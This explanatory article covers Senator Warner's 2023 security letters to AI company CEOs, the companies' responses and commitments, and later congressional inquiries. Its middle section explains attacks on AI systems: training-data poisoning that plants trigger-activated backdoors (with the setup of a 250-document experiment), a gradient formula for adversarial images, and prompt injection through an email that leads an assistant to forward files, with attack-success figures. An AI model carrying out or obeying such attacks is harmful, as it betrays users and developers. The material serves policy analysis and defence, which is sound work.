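# Senator Mark Warner's 2023 letters to AI company CEOs on security

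## What Warner asked the companies in April 2023

On 26 April 2023 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to the chief executives of ten artificial intelligence (AI) companies about the security of their systems. Warner chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and had been a technology entrepreneur before entering politics. He asked each company sixteen numbered questions and requested answers by 26 May (Warner 2023). These were letters of inquiry, which recipients may decline to answer unless a congressional committee issues a subpoena (a legally binding order to testify or hand over material).

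Warner wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Tim Cook of Apple, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, David Holz of Midjourney, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Balan Ayyar of Percipient.ai and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. He did not write to Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft were building or selling large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Midjourney and Stability AI made image generators. Scale AI prepared training data for other developers, and Percipient.ai, headed by a retired Air Force brigadier general, sold image-analysis software. Apple had not released a rival to ChatGPT. All ten nevertheless received the same text, as the Washington Examiner noted in *Warner urges leading tech firms to handle AI risks*, so some of the questions suit some recipients poorly.

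### The months before the letters

By April 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT had been open to the public for about five months and had more than 100 million monthly users, according to Reuters. Rob Joyce, cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, had warned that ChatGPT would make hackers who use AI "much more effective", VentureBeat reported in *US senator open letter calls for AI security at forefront of development*. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had called for AI regulation in March.

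In February Meta released LLaMA, a language model, for download by researchers it had approved. Within days someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. The CyberScoop article *AI firms should put security at the center of their work* dated the leak to March and cited it as one of several times people had questioned the security of the AI companies themselves.

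On 13 April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, published guidance with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of six other countries. CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023) announced three main principles for software makers: take the burden of security off customers, be open about vulnerabilities, and commit senior executives to treating security as part of product development. Warner cited this announcement in a footnote to his letters of 26 April.

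Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer also announced a push for AI legislation that month, after discussing and circulating an outline for some months. His plan would require companies to let independent experts test AI systems before release and to give users the results, according to the Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. The plan was a framework for discussion and did not yet have bill text.

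### What force the letters had

Warner signed each letter "United States Senator" and did not mention the Intelligence Committee. The signature matters because the power to compel answers belongs to committees. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explained in *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) that individual members may seek the voluntary cooperation of private persons. Unless they chair a committee, they cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena.

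Warner chaired the Intelligence Committee, but its chair cannot act alone. Under the committee's rules, which the Congressional Record printed as *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), at least five members must request an investigation before it can begin, and the chair may issue only subpoenas that the committee has authorised. The committee's *Rules of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1997) contain the same two provisions in nearly the same words, so they very probably applied in 2023 as well. Nothing in the letters indicates that five members had requested an investigation.

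Warner's letters did not legally require the companies to respond. A company could answer all, some or none of his questions, and missing the 26 May deadline had no legal consequence. By contrast, a company that receives a valid subpoena has a legal duty to comply. If it refuses, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the company must obey.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes voluntary requests like these as the usual first step in a congressional inquiry, because they are more efficient and many recipients comply at least in part. The manual also quotes the Supreme Court's 1927 observation that mere requests often fail and that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete". The ten companies had an obvious reason to be polite to a committee chair who was talking about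 regulation, but much less reason to give thorough answers.

### The case Warner made

Warner began by arguing that leaving security until late in a product's development makes it more expensive and less effective. He cited a 2010 paper on software development as evidence that addressing security early saves money, and CISA's announcement as evidence that it reduces risk. He added that over the previous five years, the speed and excitement around new technologies had often hidden their creators' failure to foresee harm.

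Warner said that AI needs ordinary computer security as well as protection against three risks he considered distinct from traditional software flaws: the data supply chain (the origin, quality and accuracy of a system's data), data poisoning (tampering with training data to make a model misbehave) and adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to make a model err). Attackers could use these to degrade a system or expose confidential training data. He thought the damage would grow as businesses built leading models into larger systems, often without working out how their parts depended on one another.

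He then turned to misuse, writing that over the previous six months researchers had repeatedly bypassed the rules of well-known public models with clever prompts, many of them foreseeable. His examples were malware, phishing, disinformation and harmful information, each with a footnote. The phishing footnote does not support his claim about timing, because it cites a *Wired* article from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. CyberScoop was less alarmed than Warner, describing AI's cybersecurity risks, such as the rapid creation of malicious code, as largely hypothetical so far.

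Warner wrote that "some level of regulation is necessary" beyond what the industry promised, and several news reports highlighted that sentence. He did not say which rules he had in mind or who would enforce them.

### The sixteen questions

Warner's sixteen numbered items contain twenty-one questions. He requested no documents. A few questions call for facts that an outsider could check, such as whether a particular plan or manual exists. Companies could answer many more by describing their own good intentions.

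**Strategy and standards (questions 1, 12, 13 and 14).** In question 1, the broadest, Warner asked for an overview of the company's security approach or strategy. In question 14, he asked how the company keeps up with changing security practice. A page of general prose would satisfy either question. Questions 12 and 13 were more specific. Warner asked which security standards the company followed, if any, whether it was helping to develop technical standards for AI, and whether it used the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. An outsider can often confirm that a company holds a security certificate or sits on a standards committee. A bare "yes" about the NIST framework would be less informative, because a company can use voluntary guidelines as much or as little as it likes.

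**Access and monitoring (questions 2, 7 and 8).** Warner asked what limits each company placed on third-party access to its model, how it watched for uses that broke its rules, how it monitored and audited its systems for breaches, and how it kept unauthorised people out. A willing company could answer specifically, for instance by describing its account checks, logs and controls on stored models. But Warner did not ask for figures, such as the number of accounts suspended for misuse or the number of employees with access to a model.

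**Testing (question 3).** Warner asked whether third parties test and evaluate the company's systems, adding "(internal or external)" after "third party". Read literally, the wording allowed a company to answer yes even if its only testers were a separate team of its own employees. Schumer's plan had been stricter, since it called for independent experts and disclosure of their findings. Warner did not ask who the testers were, what they had found or whether the company had changed anything as a result.

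**Data and documentation (questions 4 and 5).** Warner asked whether each company gave downstream users (those who build on its model) accurate and comprehensive documentation of the training data, so that they could judge whether the model suited their purpose. He also asked whether commercial users received complete documentation of the model itself, and which documentation standards the company relied on. These questions are among the easiest to check because customers either have such documents or do not, though "comprehensive" and "complete" leave room for argument. The opening part of question 4, on steps to keep inputs and outputs "secure and accurate", is much vaguer.

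In question 6, Warner asked which input sanitisation techniques the companies used to prevent prompt injection. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions, and input sanitisation is the filtering or cleaning of material before a system acts on it. This is the most technical question on the list and the only one that names a particular kind of attack. Earlier in the letter, the phrase "prompt injection" appears only in the title of a source in a footnote. Warner did single out data poisoning and adversarial examples as concerns, but neither has its own question. Question 4 comes closest to covering them.

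**Breaches and past incidents (questions 9 and 11).** In question 9 Warner asked how the company protects its systems against cyberattack, whether it has an incident response plan, and how it would alert users who had built its model into their own products. Whether a company has a plan is a matter of fact, and how it would alert users could be too. In question 11 he asked how the company had handled past security incidents. He did not ask it to list them, date them or say what was lost, so a company could describe its procedures without admitting to any incident. Meta had a recent case to discuss, if it counted the LLaMA leak as a security incident.

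In question 10, Warner asked each company to describe its process for protecting the sensitive or personal information that its system uses. Most large companies could answer by copying from their published privacy policies.

**Bias and misuse (question 15).** Warner asked only how the company was "addressing concerns" about trustworthiness, algorithmic bias, misuse and malicious use, all in a single question. It is probably the loosest of the sixteen questions, because almost any activity would count as an answer.

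In question 16, the last, Warner asks whether the company has identified security problems unique to AI that policymakers should address. He is seeking advice more than inquiring into the company's conduct, and of the sixteen questions, this one is the most clearly connected to lawmaking.

### How the press release described them

Warner's office announced the letters the same day in *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023), which reproduced their text in full. The announcement differs from the letters on one point of substance. In question 2, Warner asked what limits the companies enforced on third-party access and how they watched for rule-breaking. The announcement refers to limits on access "that undermine the ability to evaluate model fitness". The letters treat limits as a safeguard, so a company with none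 would look careless, whereas the announcement treats them as an obstacle to people who want to examine a model, so a company with strict ones would look secretive.

Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict. Anyone who read only the summary would have misunderstood what the companies had to answer. According to CyberScoop, Warner's staff had used AI to write most of the release. Warner said on Twitter that the AI had done "pretty darn well". It is unknown whether the AI drafting contributed to the discrepancy.

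### What the letters left out

Although Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, he did not mention espionage or name any foreign government in the letters. He also did not mention the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. Even the letter to Zuckerberg does not mention LLaMA.

Question 8, on unauthorised access to "systems and models", is broad enough to cover theft by an outsider, and a careful company might have discussed its model weights in its answer. The question fits insider risk less well, because insider risk is the danger that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages data or models.

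Six weeks later, on 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent a narrower letter about the leak to Meta alone. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved to have the model weights, how it had vetted them and which safeguards were meant to stop the model from spreading (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). They also requested documentation of Meta's efforts to track the leaked model. Their request was also voluntary, but it would have been harder to answer with generalities.

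In his letters, Warner also used "supply chain" more narrowly than is usual in cybersecurity, to refer only to data. He did not ask about the software libraries, chips, cloud providers or contractors that an AI company relies on. He did mention businesses that build models into larger systems, but those businesses depend on the AI company's product, and he followed up only in the part of question 9 about alerting those users.

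Warner later described the April letters as more demanding than they were. In letters of 16 August 2023 to companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House, Warner (2023) wrote that he had asked companies in April to "fully map dependencies" and to put more money, technical effort and staff into internal security. He had made neither request in April, when he mentioned unmapped dependencies as a problem but did not discuss security budgets or staffing. He also recalled asking for better documentation of systems and training data, which is closer to the April text, since questions 4 and 5 deal with documentation.

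## The security risks behind the questions

Warner's technical questions concern five kinds of harm: poisoned training data, adversarial examples, prompt injection, theft by outsiders or staff, and misuse by customers. Companies defend against each one differently, so useful answers would have differed too. Some of the best evidence about these risks appeared in 2025 and 2026, well after his letters.

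### Data poisoning

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. An attacker who gets altered text into the training data may be able to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger, and then does something the attacker chose. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

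*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples whether the model is large or small. Researchers had previously described this threat in percentages, and some earlier experiments assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data. That implied that bigger models were safer, because they train on so much text that 0.1% is an enormous amount to plant. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

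The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the standard amount of text, about twenty tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each one contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

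The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was perplexity, roughly how improbable a piece of text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and by the end of training the trigger caused increases of more than 200.

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents.

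The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied that route less. Warner could have pressed Scale AI, a supplier of training data, about this risk.

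The study has important limits. The team chose a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but such a backdoor is mostly a nuisance. They did not test whether it would survive the safety training that commercial developers carry out afterwards. In a smaller experiment, with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a commercial model in 2026. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not show that an outsider could get 250 documents past a company's filters. That seems feasible, though, since Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

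A training set of 260 billion tokens could be 99.99% clean and still contain about 15,000 poisoned documents, roughly sixty times as many as the attack needed. A more useful answer to Warner's question 4 than that percentage would list the sources of the data, say when the company copied each one, and explain how the company would notice if someone had altered a copy. It would also report what the filters had removed and whether anyone had searched the finished model for backdoors.

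### Adversarial examples

An attacker can also leave the model alone and alter what goes into it. For this risk Warner cited *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who were then at Google and OpenAI. They made small changes to pictures so that an image classifier, software that names what a picture shows, would get them wrong. Their simplest method fits on one line:

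X′ = X + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(X, y))

X is the original image, stored as a grid of colour values from 0 to 255, and X′ is the altered one. y is the correct label, such as "washer". J(X, y) is the classifier's error, which is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, shows how the error would change if each colour value rose slightly. The sign function reduces each of those changes to its direction, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) sets how far each value moves. With ε at 16, a colour value of 120 becomes 136 if raising it increases the error, or 104 if lowering it does. A person sees faint noise at most, but thousands of small changes that all increase the error can add up to a wrong answer.

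Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the trick would work outside a computer. They printed altered and unaltered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone, and gave the photographs to Inception v3, an image classifier. With ε at 16, its top prediction was correct for 36.4% of the altered pictures and 79.8% of the unaltered ones. A more elaborate method, which made finer changes, fooled the classifier more often with the original files but less often with the photographs. The classifier got only 1% of those altered files right, but 60% of the photographs, because printing and photographing had wiped out many of the changes.

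These results are now mainly of historical interest. They concern one image classifier, and the researchers had full access to it, which they needed to calculate the gradient. The researchers showed that some of their printed pictures also fooled a phone app running a different model, but they did not measure how often. The formula does not carry over directly to chatbots, because a word cannot be changed by a few percent the way a pixel's brightness can. People who attack language models mostly rely on wording instead.

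Percipient.ai sold image-analysis software, so it had perhaps the clearest reason of the ten companies to discuss adversarial examples in its answer to question 4. It could have reported the software's accuracy on ordinary and altered images, how large the alterations were, and whether the testers had access to the model weights.

### Prompt injection

The phrase "input sanitization" in question 6 comes from ordinary software security, where it often refers to protecting databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by another command could make the database treat the quotation mark as the end of the text and run the rest. Programmers can prevent this by neutralising special characters. A better defence is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.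 These defences work because database languages have strict rules about what counts as a command.

Language models have no such strict separation. An email assistant, for example, receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an incoming email as one sequence of tokens. If the email tells the assistant to forward the user's files, the assistant might do it. The attack can be written in ordinary English, so there may be no suspicious character to remove. A filter that deleted everything resembling an instruction would also remove legitimate text from recipes, contracts and many office emails. Developers can label each part of the input and train the model to ignore instructions that appear in the wrong part. This helps, but the training only makes the model more likely to respect the labels, and it sometimes fails to.

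For that reason, it makes more sense to ask how often attacks succeed than whether a company has a technique for stopping them. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed, even without added safeguards. But when the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

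The single-attempt figure therefore understates the danger from a persistent attacker, who can easily send another email. The attempts do not seem to have been independent, though. If each had had a separate 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached about 86% after only ten attempts. Probably some test scenarios were easy to attack while others resisted repeated attempts.

Later models have improved on some tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. But on coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between two of Anthropic's earlier models.

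Warner worded question 6 as if companies could "ensure that your systems are not susceptible" to prompt injection, which no language model company could honestly have promised in 2023. A company could have reported how often attacks succeeded in each setting in which it sold its model, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in place, and explained what a successful attacker would gain. An assistant that needs a person's approval before it sends an email or spends money can do less damage when an injection works. Requiring approval is arguably the more dependable defence because it does not rely on the model to recognise the attack.

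### Stolen weights and insiders

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account, watch for abuse and fix faults. It loses that control over any copy of the weights that someone takes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick. Whoever has the weights can run the model, make more copies or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

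Meta could not recall LLaMA after the leak because a company cannot cancel a file on someone else's computer the way it can cancel a stolen password. Even if a court orders a thief to delete the file, nobody can be sure that no other copies exist.

Questions 7 to 9, on breaches and unauthorised access, apply better to intruders than to employees such as Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that period, he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying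 and modifying Google's technology.

The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department did not mention model weights, so the case is better evidence of insider risk than of weight theft. Designs like these could help a rival train its own models but would not give it a finished one.

Warner's letter to Google is dated 26 April 2023, around the end of the period in which Ding made the uploads. Google could have answered question 8 accurately by describing its barriers against intruders at length, but that answer would have had little bearing on Ding, who already had privileged access. In December 2023, about seven months after Warner's deadline, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

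Federal prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. At his trial in January 2026, his lawyers argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand. The legal news service MLex quoted Chhabria as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company he was founding.

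Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reported a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported $25,000. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

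The sentence came more than three years after the last upload, so prosecution is a poor substitute for noticing uploads as they happen. A company could have given a checkable answer to questions 7 to 9 by stating how many employees could copy its model weights, whether any of them could do so alone, whether an upload to a personal account set off an alarm, and how long its security staff took to notice a test upload. The voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 did cover insider threats.

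By 2026, insiders included AI agents as well as employees. An agent working inside a company may have legitimate access to sensitive systems, as Ding did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security among the controls on the company's internal use of its own AI models.

### Misuse by customers

Someone with an ordinary account may be able to misuse a model without breaking into anything. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users sometimes get around the refusals by disguising what they want. Many requests are also hard to judge. A security tester checking a company's defences may need the same code as a criminal attacking them, so a model that refused every such request would be of little use to defenders.

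Warner's own examples from 2023 were fairly simple, with AI supplying code or text that a person still had to use against someone. On malware, he cited an Ars Technica article about hackers using the messaging app Telegram to sell a service that bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions. On phishing, he cited a 2021 *Wired* article about a test in which AI wrote better phishing emails than people did.

The Telegram service also complicates question 2, on third-party access and monitoring. When someone resells access to a model, the developer may see only the reseller's account, not the buyers. A company could have a strict list of forbidden uses and still miss the resale. A better answer than such a list would explain how the company detects resale, how many accounts it has closed for each kind of abuse, and how long the abusers had been active before it noticed.

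By September 2026, at least one of the ten companies was limiting misuse through the way it released a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use, and its additional safeguards block certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. This limit is more specific than a promise to monitor for abuse, and outsiders can test it by trying such tasks on Fable 5.1.

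A company can enforce such limits only if it runs the model itself. Stability AI, another of the ten, had released image generators that anyone could download and run. It could not close accounts or monitor activity for those copies, so most of question 2 did not apply to them.

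## What the companies answered and promised

On the day Warner sent the April letters, an Anthropic spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company thanked him for his interest and would respond in "due course". Several other recipients did not immediately return the outlet's requests for comment. No reply from any of the ten companies to Warner's sixteen questions appears to be public.

The companies may have answered Warner privately, since neither side has to publish such letters. In his next round of letters, in August 2023, Warner neither quoted an answer nor complained of a missing one. He thanked Apple, Midjourney, Scale AI and Stability AI for their "continued engagement" but left out "continued" for two companies he had not written to in April. The wording may reflect some contact in between, or just courtesy. In a letter to President Biden on 24 July, Warner (2023) also mentioned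 that leading AI companies had confided in conversations that they would not know how best to report attacks, so some information was reaching Congress by other routes.

Several of the ten companies made public statements to other senators that year. Stability AI (2023), for example, wrote to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 13 May, thirteen days before Warner's deadline, and argued that publishing models makes them safer because researchers can inspect them and help build safeguards. Its licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion banned unlawful, exploitative or misleading use. The ban would have partly answered question 2, on third-party access, though a licence does little to stop people willing to break it.

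In December, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a Senate forum in his *Written Statement* (2023) that his company supplied data work or testing to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, which had all received Warner's letter. He said that AI is only as good as its training data but did not say how Scale AI protected that data from tampering.

### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All but Amazon and Inflection had received Warner's April letter.

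The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

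The companies' promises on model weights went beyond anything Warner had asked about. They agreed to treat the weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, keep them in a suitably secure environment, and set up a "robust insider threat detection program".

However, the commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Those commitments therefore covered no model that customers could buy when the companies signed. They also would not have covered LLaMA, which was weaker than GPT-4 and whose leak had prompted some of the worry about model weights.

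Three more of Warner's ten recipients later signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Two of them, Scale AI and Stability AI, were among eight companies that signed on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed the threshold for this group. The commitments applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's best existing one, so a new Stability AI model could be covered even if it was far weaker than GPT-4.

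Apple signed the voluntary commitments in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). This brought the number of signers to sixteen. Midjourney and Percipient.ai had not signed.

### The thirteen letters of August 2023

On 16 August Warner (2023) wrote to the seven July signers and to six companies that had not signed: Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Percipient.ai was the only April recipient that did not get an August letter, and Warner did not explain why.

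Warner praised the companies that had signed the July commitments and asked them no questions. He urged them to apply all the commitments to their less capable models, which he thought were misused most often, partly because more people use them. He also wanted companies to add new consumer protections through their development practices, licence terms and monitoring after release. These would guard against nonconsensual sexual images, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), real-time facial recognition without legal safeguards, and help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical agents. He did not raise data poisoning or prompt injection again.

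Warner told the other six companies that he had hoped to see them sign, and asked each of them five questions:

1. Was it talking to the administration about joining?
2. Was it already doing some or all of what the commitments described?
3. If not, was it willing to make them?
4. Would it make further commitments, especially against the abuses he had listed for the signers?
5. What else should future commitments include?

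A company could answer the first four questions with a yes or a no, and Warner set no deadline. His office described a more demanding request in *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023), writing that he wanted a response "detailing the steps they plan to take" on security and transparency.

Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House commitments 27 days later. Warner's letters may have influenced their decision, but six other companies signed the same day, and he had not written to any of them in April or August. Apple took almost a year to sign.

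### Warner's claim about the April letter

In the August letters to signers, Warner wrote that their commitments "memorialize many of the commitments sought in my April letter". But he had not asked for commitments in April. His only specific request, in the text his office published, was that companies answer his questions by 26 May. On a generous reading, he implied others, since he urged companies to put security first, and asking whether a company has an incident response plan suggests that it should have one.

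Warner's account of his April letters began to change on the day the companies signed. In a note under the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023), his staff wrote that the letters had asked companies for information and also to "commit to a series of best practices". Three days later, in his letter to Biden, Warner first claimed that he had asked the companies to devote more money and staff to internal security. He repeated the claim to the companies in August.

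That request is not in the April letter, but it resembles the White House commitment on model weights, which begins with a promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". Warner may have read the July commitment into his own letter, or someone on his staff may have summarised the letter loosely once and the office kept reusing the summary.

The April questions and the July commitments both cover testing, bias, privacy and unauthorised access, and both mention NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The White House was stricter on testing, because it wanted both internal and external tests while Warner's wording allowed either. But the commitments leave out several of Warner's more concrete questions, about prompt injection, past incidents, documentation of training data, and warning businesses that had built on the companies' models. They also include rewards for reporting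 flaws and labels for AI-generated images, which Warner had not asked about.

The overlap in subjects between Warner's letters and the commitments is weak evidence that the letters caused them. Schumer had called for independent testing before Warner wrote. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House then held a meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices at the companies' request. That meeting is at least as plausible a source for the security commitments as Warner's letters. Neither the July text nor the September announcement mentions Warner.

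### OpenAI's 2023 breach

Early in 2023, before Warner's letter arrived, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a company meeting in April 2023, the same month as Warner's letter, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

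The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people. The Star also ran the report, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The two people said executives had kept quiet because the hacker took no customer or partner information and seemed to be a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the underlying problem.

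Anything OpenAI may have told Warner about the breach has not been made public. Question 11 did not ask for a list of past incidents, so OpenAI could have answered that it finds the cause of an incident, fixes it and informs its staff. That answer would have been consistent with the Times report, but Warner would not have learned from it that someone had stolen details of the company's technology. Even if OpenAI did tell him, the public did not find out for more than a year.

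### The 2024 inquiries

Warner's next large inquiry is much better documented publicly. In February 2024 a group of technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. On 14 May Warner sent the signers nine questions about how they were carrying it out and gave them ten days to reply. The letter is in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024).

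On 7 August Warner published the replies. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) lists twenty companies that answered and four that did not (Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota). Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) counted nineteen replies at the time, so one may have come in late. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had all received the April 2023 letter, and all six answered this one, which was about elections.

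The replies are public. Anna Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, replied five days late with a four-page letter. Outsiders could check some of the details she gave. For example, OpenAI was attaching origin data to images from its DALL·E 3 model, and ChatGPT was directing Americans who asked where to vote to an official website. Other parts were vaguer. She said that a tool for detecting DALL·E 3 images had shown "high accuracy" but gave no figure, and she did not give the engagement rate Warner had requested for the company's public education work.

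Warner criticized the replies as a group, citing "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how the companies enforced their policies. He was also disappointed that few offered clear ways to report impersonation. He has made no comparable public assessment of any answers to the April 2023 letter.

Warner followed up with letters on elections in March 2026. This time he listed the measures he wanted, such as licence terms requiring resellers to label AI-generated media, and invited companies to commit to them publicly (Warner, 2026). His later description of the April 2023 letter fits these letters much better than it fits the April 2023 letter itself.

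The other inquiry of 2024 was about OpenAI alone. On 22 July, less than three weeks after the Times report, Warner and four other senators sent Altman twelve questions, which the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published. Several were sharper than the April 2023 versions. The senators asked whether "independent experts" could test OpenAI's systems before release, which ruled out the in-house testers that the 2023 wording had allowed. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and asked for documentation of how OpenAI planned to meet its White House commitments. Citing the Times report, they asked how the company would prevent the theft of a model, research or intellectual property. They did not ask what the hacker had taken in 2023 or whether there had been other breaches.

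Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied within about ten days. According to NDTV (2024), he said OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, and would not enforce most agreements that barred former employees from criticising it. He also pointed to a new safety and security committee. NDTV's account does not mention an answer about theft.

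Other members of Congress have found OpenAI's answers on safety and security inadequate. About a week after Kwon's reply, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman, citing a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of the company's conduct, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). In 2026 Representative Greg Casar complained that the company had not answered questions about a security incident.

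### How the signers scored

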